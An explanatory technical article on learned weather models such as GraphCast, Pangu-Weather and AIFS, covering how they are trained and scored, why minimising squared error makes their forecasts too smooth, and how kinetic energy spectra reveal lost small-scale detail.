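# High benchmark skill without physical consistency in learned weather models, and what it implies for language models

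## What are learned weather models, and what does it mean for one to beat a numerical model?

A weather model is a computer program that takes an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and returns an estimate of its state hours or days later. From the 1950s until very recently, only numerical models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, were good enough for national weather services. Since 2022, learned weather models, which meteorologists also call emulators, have caught up with them. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Most of these networks have no equations of motion written into them.

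The best learned models now match or beat the best numerical model on the accuracy scores forecasting centres have long used, with a small fraction of the computation. Many of them also produce forecasts that are too smooth, have winds that don't fit the pressure patterns, or make hurricanes too weak. Explaining how a model can score well and still make these errors requires looking at what a benchmark score measures. The same question arises for language models, whose test scores people often read as evidence of understanding.

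### How a numerical model makes a forecast

Researchers usually compare learned weather models with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the numerical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each IFS forecast starts from the analysis, which is a best guess of the current state of the whole atmosphere, because instruments sample the atmosphere only in places. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre produces the analysis by data assimilation, which combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast made a few hours earlier.

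The model then moves that state forward in small steps, applying the conservation of momentum, mass, energy and water across the grid. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of the IFS among its physical models. That version has grid points about 9 km apart on 137 levels, and each step covers 450 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. Approximate formulas called parameterisations represent clouds, radiation and other processes too fine for the grid. A forecast's lead time is the interval between its start and the moment it describes.

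The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) puts the present practical limit of prediction in the middle latitudes at about ten days and the intrinsic limit at about fifteen. Forecasting centres therefore also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. ECMWF's has a control run and 50 perturbed members, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The average of the members, called the ensemble mean, scores very well on average error but is not a realistic weather state.

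### ERA5, and how a network learns from it

Training a network requires a long, gap-free record of past weather, which observations alone do not provide. ERA5 is such a record, known as a reanalysis. ECMWF used data assimilation to combine past observations with a 2016 version of its model, reconstructing the atmosphere hour by hour from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 30 km. ERA5 stays close to observations for large-scale pressure, temperature and wind, but its rainfall can differ considerably from rain gauge records.

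Training goes roughly as follows. The developers give the network the ERA5 state at one moment, often with the state six hours earlier, and the network returns a guess at the state six hours later. For GraphCast, a model described below, a state consists of six variables at 37 levels and five at the surface, at each of about a million grid points. A program compares the guess with what ERA5 holds for that later time, computes an average error, and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so as to reduce it. It repeats this over some forty years of weather. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, give the general form of one step, which in slightly altered notation is

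$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + N_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $N_\theta$ is the network with its weights $\theta$, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The network thus learns the change in the weather over one step. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the network its own output as the next input. After $n$ steps the lead time is $n\Delta t$, and ten days take 40 six-hour steps.

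Errors build up along such a chain, and developers have dealt with this in different ways. GraphCast was trained on chains of up to twelve steps, so that errors three days ahead also counted. Pangu-Weather uses four networks, trained for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to take as few steps as possible. A 31-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step. Training on average error also tends to smooth the forecast.

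Once trained, a learned model needs far less computing than a numerical one. GraphCast took four weeks to train on 32 of Google's specialised processors, but it can then produce a forecast in about a minute on one. A 15-day run of the IFS takes 52 minutes on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each, according to Rasp and colleagues.

Seven models recur in the literature. The original versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and FuXi each produce a single forecast. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a graph neural network. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud, is a transformer, the network design behind most language models. FourCastNet, from NVIDIA and partners, is a modified vision transformer. FuXi, from Fudan University, is a chain of three transformers, each covering five days of a 15-day forecast. AIFS, from ECMWF, combines a graph network with a transformer. NeuralGCM, from Google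 Research, is a hybrid model that solves the equations for the large scales and learns the rest. Both AIFS and NeuralGCM have single-forecast and ensemble versions. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which generates each member of an ensemble by gradually turning random noise into a weather state.

### The scores

The headline score for a single forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE). Take the difference between forecast and truth at every grid point and start date, square it, average the squares, and take the root:

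$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TIJ}\sum_{t,i,j} w_i\,(f_{tij}-o_{tij})^2}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $o$ is the reference value taken as the truth, $t$ runs over the $T$ dates, and $i$ and $j$ run over the $I$ latitudes and $J$ longitudes. The weight $w_i$ corrects for grid cells shrinking towards the poles. A lower score is better, and because the errors are squared, one large miss raises the score more than several small ones.

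The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) instead measures whether the forecast has its departures from normal in the right places. Subtract the long-term average for that place and time of year, $c$, from both forecast and truth, giving $f' = f - c$ and $o' = o - c$, and correlate the two maps:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum w_i f'_{ij}\,o'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum w_i f'^{\,2}_{ij}\;\sum w_i o'^{\,2}_{ij}}}$$

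averaged over dates. A perfect forecast gets 1. ECMWF regards a forecast as having lost its value for placing large weather systems once the figure drops below 0.6.

Ensembles need a score for a whole distribution, and the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one quantity at one place,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $Y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws. The first term is the typical miss; the second gives credit for spread. Say the temperature turns out to be 10°C. A flat forecast of 8°C scores 2. A forecast that gives 8°C and 12°C equal chances also misses by 2 every time, but its two draws differ by 2 on average, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1. In expectation the score is lowest when the forecast distribution matches the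 real one. It works through one quantity at one place at a time, however, and so carries no information on whether neighbouring values fit together.

The wavenumber of a pattern is the number of its waves that fit around the globe, so a higher wavenumber means a smaller scale. Wavenumber 100 corresponds to waves about 400 km long, since the Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km.

### What "beating" a numerical model has meant

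Most claims that a learned model beats a numerical one refer to comparisons like those in WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark that Rasp and colleagues built at Google with ECMWF scientists. Its headline upper-air variables are geopotential at 500 hPa (the height of that pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, multiplied by gravity, which traces the large-scale flow), temperature and wind at 850 hPa, and humidity at 700 hPa. Near the ground, they are temperature, wind speed, sea-level pressure and daily rainfall. Lead times run from hours to two weeks, and the test year is 2020. The benchmark scores learned models against ERA5 and the IFS against ECMWF's own operational analysis, because scoring the IFS against ERA5 would give it an error at the very start of the forecast. It also regrids every forecast to 1.5°, about 170 km at the equator, before scoring, so finer detail barely affects the results.

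Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi and NeuralGCM compared well with the IFS's high-resolution single forecast on RMSE. They also had lower errors than the IFS ensemble mean for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble mean was best. But the IFS single forecast did better on rainfall, which the benchmark scores using dry, light and heavy categories.

Different starting data complicate the comparison. In such tests, learned models usually start from ERA5, while the IFS starts from its operational analysis. For a forecast starting at 12 UTC, ERA5 uses observations from 09 to 21 UTC, while the operational analysis uses only those from 09 to 15 UTC (Bonavita, 2023, *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*). A model that starts from ERA5 therefore benefits from up to six more hours of observations, which would not be available in real-time forecasting. Bonavita,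 who works at ECMWF, estimates that this adds roughly six hours of forecast skill.

He then removed the advantage by starting Pangu-Weather from the IFS's own analyses, which, if anything, puts a network trained on ERA5 at a disadvantage. Over the winter of 2018–19, the two models had similar errors for the first three days. Pangu-Weather was marginally better from day three to day ten, but it remained well behind the ensemble mean. Rasp and colleagues also found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast each scored very similarly whether their forecasts started from ERA5 or from operational analyses. The advantage therefore improves learned models' scores somewhat, but it does not explain their success.

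The most recent comparison had similar results. WP-MIP, a World Meteorological Organization project, collected ten-day forecasts for 2024 from 11 forecasting centres, including one set in which every model started from ECMWF's analysis. It scored the forecasts against the analyses of several centres to avoid favouring any one model. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that, for temperature at 500 hPa, the learned models that adopted GraphCast's design had errors close to those of ECMWF's numerical model, the most accurate physical model. ECMWF's learned model had even lower errors.

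### Learned models in daily use

Several centres now run learned models in regular service alongside numerical models. At ECMWF, the single-forecast AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF added the ensemble version, with 51 forecasts, on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026 it upgraded both versions together with the IFS and ended its real-time runs of models developed elsewhere (ECMWF, 2026). In the United States, the national weather and ocean agency, NOAA, announced three operational systems in December 2025: a single-forecast learned model called AIGFS, a learned ensemble, and a combination of that ensemble with the agency's physics-based one (NOAA, 2025). NOAA (2025) estimates that a 16-day AIGFS forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing of its main numerical model. Britain's Met Office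 is more reserved. Its *Exploring future forecasting* (November 2026) calls physics-based prediction the foundation of its forecasts and describes learned models as a complement, with Google's WeatherNext 3 under experimental assessment.

It is not yet practical to replace numerical models with learned ones. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues point out that learned models produce only some of the fields that a weather service must deliver. Learned models also depend on numerical models for their training data and usually for their starting states. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that, when ECMWF was preparing the 2026 upgrade, feeding the revised IFS analysis to the older AIFS raised its errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. The team had to fine-tune the network on the new analyses. A prototype at ECMWF now forecasts in real time directly from observations,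 without an analysis, but it is not part of the operational service.

### Accuracy and physical consistency

All the scores above measure accuracy, which is how close a forecast is to what happened. Physical consistency is how well a forecast agrees with known physical relations between variables, scales and times, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

If a town stays dry tomorrow, a forecast of −0.1 mm of rain is off by only a tenth of a millimetre, but it is physically impossible. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite learned forecasts that contained negative rainfall, and ECMWF now sets a floor at zero in both versions of AIFS. Another forecast might contain a fully formed storm, with winds circling a deep low and rain where the air rises, but place it 300 km too far east. That forecast scores badly all around the storm, although the weather it describes could occur.

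Negative rain is easy to spot because it shows up in a single number. Most inconsistencies are between numbers that each look plausible alone. Outside the tropics, for instance, the large-scale wind can be calculated approximately from the pressure pattern, because the force from high to low pressure and the deflecting effect of the Earth's rotation almost cancel. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. Bonavita used it to test Pangu-Weather by computing the wind implied by the network's pressure forecast and comparing it with the network's wind forecast. This consistency test doesn't require knowing what the weather turned out to be.

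A model can become more physically realistic without scoring better. Clare and colleagues found that the second version of the single-forecast AIFS had less smoothing and a more realistic pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics, but these gains did not directly improve its verification scores.

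## Why does minimising average error make forecasts smooth?

A more realistic forecast does not always score better, because once the weather becomes partly unpredictable, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is smoother than real weather. Most developers of single-forecast models train them to minimise this error.

### The forecast with the lowest expected error

A network cannot forecast next week's weather exactly, because the starting state $x$ it receives contains errors and omits everything finer than the grid. Many different futures are compatible with $x$. Let $Y$ be the value to forecast, such as the temperature over Paris in five days. The conditional mean, $m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$, is the average of the values $Y$ could take given $x$, weighted by their probabilities.

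Suppose the forecast is some number $f$. Its miss, $Y-f$, is the sum of $Y-m$ and $m-f$. Squaring that sum and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + (m-f)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $Y-m$ averages to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the outcomes, which no forecast can change. The second is zero only if $f = m$. The conditional mean therefore has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast.

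ERA5 contains many similar states that led to different weather, though never exactly the same state twice. A network trained on it uses a single set of weights for all of them. The weights that minimise the squared error over the whole record give a forecast close to the average of the outcomes that followed similar states.

Pangu-Weather's developers chose the average absolute error instead of the squared error as the loss, the quantity that training minimises, because, as Bonavita notes, they found that it helped training converge faster. Raising the forecast $f$ slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it. The expected absolute error is therefore lowest at the median, where outcomes above and below are equally likely. Suppose a town has a 40% chance of 10 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry. The best forecast is 4 mm under squared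 error, an amount that will not fall, and zero under absolute error. For a symmetrical distribution, such as the normal, the mean and the median are the same, so the two losses smooth forecasts in the same way.

Minimising the error at every grid point produces a map of averages. Rasp and colleagues point out that such a map, like an ensemble mean, is not a realistic weather state. A numerical model avoids this problem because it uses physical equations to step a single state forward. Its forecast therefore describes one possible course of the weather, even when that forecast is wrong.

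### The double penalty

Suppose a storm appears as a pulse of height 10 that is equally likely to fall in box A or box B, leaving the other box at zero. A sharp forecast that puts the whole pulse in A is perfect half the time. The other half, it is off by 10 in both boxes, for a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200, so its expected squared error is 100. Forecasting zero in both boxes misses the pulse every time and also has an expected squared error of 100. Forecasting 5 in each box gives a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50, whichever box the pulse falls in.

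The forecast with the lowest expected squared error thus describes something that cannot happen. Meteorologists call the error of 200 the double penalty, because it counts a misplaced storm twice, once where the forecast put it and again where it occurred. The more uncertain the storm's position, the flatter the best forecast. With ten equally likely boxes, the best forecast is 1 in each, which has an expected squared error of 90, compared with 180 for a sharp guess. Absolute error doesn't favour the sharp guess either. With two boxes, all three forecasts have an expected absolute error of 10. With ten boxes, forecasting no storm is best, with an expected error of 10 compared with 18 for the sharp guess.

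Numerical modellers knew the double penalty as a nuisance in evaluation long before learned models, because a finer grid produced more detail and so more features to misplace. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that it does more harm in a loss function, because the network then learns to weaken features it cannot place accurately.

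Small features suffer most. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, work out the cost of forecasting a wave of the right size in the wrong position. If the wave has amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $k$, and the forecast shifts it by an angle $\Delta\theta$ around the globe, the average squared error is

$$A^2\,[1-\cos(k\,\Delta\theta)]$$

Omitting the wave gives a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. Including it at full strength gives a larger error once the shift exceeds a sixth of its wavelength, which is about 70 km for waves 400 km long and about 1,300 km for waves 8,000 km long. A 100 km error in position therefore makes a forecast with the shorter waves at full strength score worse than one without them, but it adds little error for the longer waves.

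### The same result, scale by scale

A forecast usually gets a pattern partly right, and correlation measures how far. Subich and colleagues use this to calculate how strong the forecast pattern should be. Let the truth vary around its normal value with variance $s^2$, and let the forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + s^2 - 2r\sigma s$$

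For a given $r$, the error is lowest when $\sigma = rs$. The best forecast therefore has variance $r^2s^2$, only a fraction $r^2$ of the true energy, and its error is $(1-r^2)s^2$. A forecast with the same correlation but the realistic variance $s^2$ has error $2(1-r)s^2$.

| Correlation $r$ | Energy kept by the best forecast | Error of the best forecast | Error with full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
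| 0.9 | 81% | 0.19 $s^2$ | 0.20 $s^2$ |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.51 $s^2$ | 0.60 $s^2$ |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 $s^2$ | 1.00 $s^2$ |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.96 $s^2$ | 1.60 $s^2$ |

When a pattern is highly predictable, smoothing barely reduces the error. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variance has the same mean squared error, $s^2$, as a flat forecast of normal conditions. Below 0.5, it scores worse than the flat forecast, even though it still contains information about the weather.

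The calculation applies to each scale separately. A weather map is a sum of waves of different wavenumbers, and a forecast's total squared error is the sum of its errors at each wavenumber. Subich and colleagues show that the error is lowest when, at every wavenumber, the ratio of forecast amplitude to true amplitude equals the correlation between the two. Small scales become unpredictable first, so they fade first, and the fading spreads to larger scales as the lead time grows. Garg and colleagues derive an equivalent result from the conditional mean, showing that the energy missing at each wavenumber equals the variance there that the starting state does not determine.

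Subich and colleagues observed this during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast with a 1° grid, by tracking temperature variations with wavelengths of about 400 km. After a brief adjustment from random output, the amplitude ratio and the correlation stayed close to each other. The network learned to suppress these waves faster than it learned to predict them. It first smoothed them, then partly restored them as its predictions improved.

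### Why training over several steps adds to the smoothing

Most of the weather is predictable over six hours, so the best six-hour forecast is nearly sharp. If developers train a network only on single six-hour steps and chain the steps together afterwards, the training doesn't penalise detail that will be in the wrong place by day three. Rollout training, which GraphCast's developers used, trains the network on chains of steps, so errors at the later steps count too. Forecasts correlate less with the actual weather at those steps, so the lowest error requires a smoother state. Because the same weights produce every step, the smoothing can begin early in the forecast. GraphCast already smooths fine scales noticeably after six hours.

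Developers accept this smoothing because rollout training reduces errors at longer lead times and, as Beucler and colleagues explain, makes forecasts less likely to drift into states unlike any in the training data. Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, retrained GraphCast in stages with longer and longer chains. Smoothing increased at each stage, most noticeably between two-day and three-day chains, but so did the correlation with the truth. Smoothing can raise the correlation because it removes the unpredictable part of a pattern, so a larger share of what remains matches what happened.

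*A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) tests a regional model for Europe with and without rollout training. Rollout training significantly lowered the model's activity, the standard deviation of its departures from normal, for every variable.

The models in WP-MIP show how far this smoothing can go. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report that the German weather service trained its learned model only on single three-hour steps. The model kept the most small-scale energy of any learned model in the project, but its errors grew faster. Some of that energy may come from its finer grid and more detailed training data. The Chinese weather service instead tuned its model on chains of steps out to day ten. Beyond day seven, that model had the lowest errors of all for temperature at 500 hPa. By day ten, it had also lost energy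 in waves as long as 8,000 km, the size of the largest weather patterns. Its error and energy both resembled those of an ensemble mean.

### Are learned models really conditional means?

If networks learn conditional means, their forecasts should resemble the mean of a good ensemble, which estimates the same quantity. Bonavita tested this by comparing the energy of Pangu-Weather's forecasts with that of the ECMWF ensemble mean at each wavenumber. Pangu-Weather's forecasts had more energy than the ensemble mean at some wavenumbers and less at others.

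At 12 and 24 hours, the ensemble mean had almost as much energy as ERA5 at all the scales examined. Its members had hardly begun to diverge, so averaging them removed little. Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its energy above about wavenumber 60, in waves shorter than roughly 700 km. By day five, the ensemble mean had lost energy in waves the size of ordinary highs and lows, because its members now differed at those scales. Pangu-Weather kept too much energy there to be a mean. Above about wavenumber 120 to 140, it had no more energy than the ensemble mean. Where it had less, the finite size of the ensemble may be part of the reason, since averaging 50 unrelated patterns still leaves a fiftieth of their energy.

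Pangu-Weather's forecasts are therefore not equivalent to an ensemble mean. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) explain much of the mismatch in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*. They conclude that a perfectly trained network follows the mean of the forecast distribution only over the lead times included in its loss. Their poster, *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, gives the reasoning. Training pushes the network towards the expected next state, which the mean of a numerical model's ensemble can approximate. Where a wave is unpredictable, its crests and troughs fall in different places in different ensemble members and cancel in the average, leaving a smooth field.

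Pangu-Weather's training steps cover at most 24 hours, so its loss does not account for what is unpredictable five days ahead. That would explain why its five-day forecasts keep too much energy in large weather systems. It would also explain why ECMWF's ensemble mean overtakes the single-forecast learned models after three to six days in WeatherBench 2, since a true conditional mean for day ten should do at least as well as an ensemble's estimate of it.

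The missing energy on day one needs another explanation, because Pangu-Weather is then smoother than the mean it should be following. One likely reason is that its small-scale forecasts correlate less well with the truth than the best possible forecasts would. The $r^2$ rule applies to the correlation a network actually achieves, so a network that predicts 500 km waves poorly lowers its error by weakening them, even if a better network could have predicted them.

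Selz and colleagues compared their theory with forecasts from GraphCast, GenCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a large learned model from Microsoft. In the record of their data, *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026), they qualify the result by saying that an ideal network "approximately" follows the mean. They also propose comparing models more fairly by weakening the numerical forecast at each scale until it is as smooth as the learned one before computing the errors. Otherwise, part of a learned model's lead may come from smoothing alone. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers had already compared the model with optimally blurred forecasts and found that smoothing did not account for all of its skill.

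### A loss that separates strength from position

If the squared error causes the smoothing, a different loss should remove it. Subich and colleagues tested this by changing GraphCast's loss and leaving its design alone. They started by rewriting the squared error at each wavenumber as two terms:

$$\left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_f P_o}\,(1-C)$$

Here $P_f$ is the energy of the forecast at that wavenumber, $P_o$ is the energy of the truth, and $C$ is the correlation between them. The first term is an error in strength. The second is an error in pattern, but it also contains the forecast's strength. When the correlation is below 1, a weaker forecast makes the second term smaller. Their modified loss, which they call AMSE, replaces the factor that allows this:

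$$\left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2 + 2\max(P_f, P_o)\,(1-C)$$

Under the modified loss, a forecast can no longer reduce the pattern error by being weaker than the truth. If the correlation is 0.5 and the true energy is 1, a forecast with a quarter of the true energy has an ordinary squared error of 0.75, while one with the full energy has an error of 1. The modified loss is 1.25 for the weak forecast and still 1 for the full-energy forecast. The forecast with the lowest loss therefore has realistic strength at every scale, however poor the correlation.

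The team retrained the public quarter-degree version of GraphCast with the new loss, using ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. They started with single-step forecasts and worked up to chains of 12 steps. The retraining took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They then tested the model on weather from 2022.

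To summarise the change, they used effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model still holds realistic variability. They set the limit where a forecast has lost 25% of its energy. In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast reached this limit at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of about 1,250 km, although its grid spacing is only about 28 km. The retrained model never lost energy in this way. Its longer forecasts instead had too much energy at scales below about 160 km, which they took as its effective resolution. The small scales are far stronger than before, but the often-quoted improvement from 1,250 km to 160 km compares a limit set by smoothing with one set by excess energy.

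#### What the sharper forecasts cost

Subich and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using improvised ensembles of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, rather than the RMSE of single forecasts. The RMSE of the ensemble mean barely changed, and the CRPS generally improved. For geopotential at 500 hPa and 7.5 days, the CRPS fell from 162.5 to 153.3 m²/s². But retraining with the ordinary squared error instead lowered it to 155.7, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the extra training.

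Averaging nine forecasts also hides most of the increase in error that comes from making each one sharp. For a single forecast, the formulas above imply that restoring full variance multiplies the squared error at each scale by $2/(1+r)$. This raises the RMSE by about 15% at a correlation of 0.5, and the increase approaches 41% as the correlation approaches zero. The increase for a whole map is smaller as long as the large scales, which hold most of the energy, remain predictable.

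Sharper forecasts can have larger average errors in other models too. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned ensemble whose individual forecasts are sharp because its developers trained it with a loss for whole distributions. The paper reports that single forecasts from the ensemble lose skill at long lead times, when the scores favour blurry predictions. In WP-MIP, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues examined hybrids that steer a numerical model towards the large-scale forecast of a learned one. The hybrids' errors in temperature at 500 hPa were 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than those of the learned models that guided them, apparently because the numerical part adds realistic smaller-scale variability.

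#### How far the loss is to blame

The strongest evidence comes from control runs by Subich and colleagues, who retrained the same network with the ordinary squared error and with the absolute error. Both versions still smoothed fine scales too much, although the absolute error gave moderately sharper forecasts at wavelengths between about 250 and 1,250 km. Only the modified loss kept the finest scales at full strength. Since the network, data and training schedule were the same in each run, the choice of loss must account for the difference.

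Garg and colleagues found the same pattern across ten learned models. The seven they list as trained on squared error lost small-scale energy despite very different designs, while the three trained with other losses largely kept it. They include Pangu-Weather among the seven, but Bonavita reports that it was trained on absolute error. Theory predicts smoothing with either loss.

The loss is not the only cause. In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026) distinguish the statistical damping of small scales from two faults with other origins. One is aliasing, in which a network's design makes fine detail appear falsely at other scales. The other is leftover fine-scale noise, which they trace to the network's parameters. Some designs also filter out detail directly. Beucler and colleagues cite AIFS, which passes the weather through a coarser grid and back, and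 FourCastNet, which discards the highest wavenumbers. Even the retrained GraphCast smoothed intermediate scales slightly after rollout training. Subich and colleagues suspect this happens because each forecast must also serve as a good starting point for the next step, a requirement the new loss does not address.

Restoring energy at small scales doesn't make those scales predictable. After single-step retraining alone, GraphCast's excess noise began at about 450 km, and its longer forecasts matched the truth less well at every scale. The modified loss is also poorly suited to rainfall, which is patchy and never negative, and CRPS for rainfall worsened at short lead times. The loss is calculated separately for each variable, so no term compares the wind with the pressure.

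## What do kinetic energy spectra show about small scales?

Smoothing is hard to judge by eye. On ordinary charts of pressure and wind three days ahead, Bonavita found no striking difference between Pangu-Weather and the IFS, except that Pangu-Weather's contours were somewhat smoother. The kinetic energy spectrum, which shows how much of the wind's energy is at each wavenumber, makes the difference measurable.

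### From a wind field to a spectrum

The calculation starts with maps of the eastward wind $u$ and the northward wind $v$ on one pressure surface at one moment. A spherical harmonic transform rewrites each map as a sum of standard wave patterns on the sphere, much as a Fourier transform rewrites a sound as a sum of pure tones. Two whole numbers label each pattern: the total wavenumber $k$, which gives its scale, and the zonal wavenumber $m$, which runs from $-k$ to $k$ and gives the number of waves around a circle of latitude. For each pattern, the transform returns a complex number whose size is the pattern's strength and whose angle, called the phase, determines where the crests and troughs lie.

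A kilogram of moving air has kinetic energy equal to half its speed squared. The spectrum therefore adds up half the squared strengths of all patterns that share a wavenumber. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, write it as

$$E(k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=-k}^{k}\left(|\hat{u}_{k,m}|^2+|\hat{v}_{k,m}|^2\right)$$

where the hats mark the transformed winds. With suitable scaling, the sum of $E(k)$ over all wavenumbers equals the average kinetic energy of the original map. Researchers usually average the spectrum over many dates and plot it on logarithmic axes, because the largest waves hold thousands of times more energy than the smallest.

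### What the slopes mean

On logarithmic axes, the atmosphere's kinetic energy spectrum falls along two nearly straight lines. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra*, describe a slope of about −3 at synoptic scales, those of ordinary highs and lows, and −5/3 in the mesoscale, which covers smaller systems such as thunderstorm clusters and fronts. Definitions of the mesoscale's upper limit range from about 400 to 1,000 km. Halving the wavelength divides the energy by eight where the slope is −3, but by only about 3.2 where it is −5/3. The atmosphere therefore has much more small-scale motion than it would if the steeper slope continued.

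Turbulence theory explains these numbers by a simple argument about units. Suppose that large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a steady rate $\varepsilon$, and that the spectrum in between depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $k$. The only combination with the right units is

$$E(k) \propto \varepsilon^{2/3}k^{-5/3}$$

Large-scale flow is nearly horizontal, and in such flow enstrophy, the mean squared spin of the air, passes steadily to smaller scales. If it passes at a rate $\eta$, the same argument gives $E(k) \propto \eta^{2/3}k^{-3}$.

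The −3 range fits this theory fairly well, but researchers still dispute what produces the mesoscale spectrum. In *Convective and orographic origins of the mesoscale kinetic energy spectrum*, Kouhen, Storer and colleagues (2024) mapped the spectrum's slope around the world and found that mountains and rainfall make it significantly shallower in the lower atmosphere. A realistic mesoscale spectrum may depend on processes that neither formula includes.

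The slopes also affect how far ahead anyone can forecast. An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its speed, and this time is proportional to $(k^3E)^{-1/2}$. With a −3 slope, it is the same at every scale. With a −5/3 slope, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time, so errors in small eddies grow fast and then spread to larger ones. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce this fast early growth and so behaved as if the atmosphere were predictable without limit.

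### Where Pangu-Weather loses energy

Bonavita computed spectra for temperature and wind speed at 850 and 250 hPa, after putting all the data on Pangu-Weather's quarter-degree grid. The wind spectra use wind speed instead of the two wind components, so they are not strictly kinetic energy spectra, but they are read in the same way. The IFS forecasts stayed close to ERA5 up to about wavenumber 200, a wavelength of about 200 km. At higher wavenumbers they had more energy, probably because the IFS ran on a grid of about 9 km and ERA5 on one of about 31 km. Pangu-Weather's forecasts began to have less energy than ERA5 between wavenumbers 60 and 80, at wavelengths of 500 to 700 km.

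The IFS spectra also hardly changed between lead times of 12 hours and five days. Bonavita also checked forecasts that ECMWF had made with the older model version behind ERA5, starting from ERA5 itself, and found their spectra almost indistinguishable from ERA5's. Running a numerical model forward therefore does not smooth the weather as running Pangu-Weather does. Pangu-Weather lost most of its energy in the first 24 hours and little more after that. Bonavita attributes the small later loss to its 24-hour network, which reaches day five in five steps.

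In the journal version of the study, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), Bonavita added GraphCast and FourCastNet. He concluded that none of the three models properly reproduces weather at the mesoscale and slightly larger scales.

### A common test for five models

PhysMetrics.Weather is an open-source set of nine measures of physical consistency. Three describe the spectrum, three track the conservation of mass and energy, and three compare variables with one another. Kasteleyn and colleagues applied it to forecasts in the public WeatherBench 2 archive, using one ten-day forecast from each day of 2020 and ERA5 as the reference. They kept each forecast on its archived grid, rather than the 1.5° grid used for WeatherBench 2 scores, because regridding would itself remove small scales.

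The spectra use winds at 500 hPa, well above the friction of the ground. Effective resolution is the wavelength at which the ratio of the forecast's energy to ERA5's falls below 50% and stays there for five consecutive wavenumbers. A smaller value means the forecast keeps more detail.

| Model | 12 hours | 120 hours | 240 hours | Stated native resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 112 km | 112 km | 112 km | 112 km |
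| NeuralGCM | 315 km | 315 km | 315 km | 315 km |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 486 km | 505 km | 112 km |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 870 km | 1,127 km | 112 km |
| FuXi | 334 km | 726 km | 3,128 km | 112 km |

GraphCast loses detail faster than Pangu-Weather, as expected from its training on three-day chains. The 111.5 km in the last column is the Earth's circumference divided by 359, which is one less than half the number of grid rows and a common cut-off for a spherical harmonic transform. A quarter-degree grid can hold waves as short as 56 km, because its points are about 28 km apart at the equator and the shortest wave spans two intervals. NeuralGCM's 315.2 km is the circumference divided by 127, which follows from the same cut-off rule on its coarser 0.7° grid.

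These "native" values therefore appear to be the shortest wavelengths that the test examines. The IFS and NeuralGCM have their native values at every lead time, which shows only that they never lost half their energy within the tested range. At 12 hours, Pangu-Weather had already lost half its energy at some scales, while NeuralGCM had not done so at any scale tested for it. Pangu-Weather's smaller value in the table, 269 km compared with 315 km, therefore does not mean that its forecasts are sharper.

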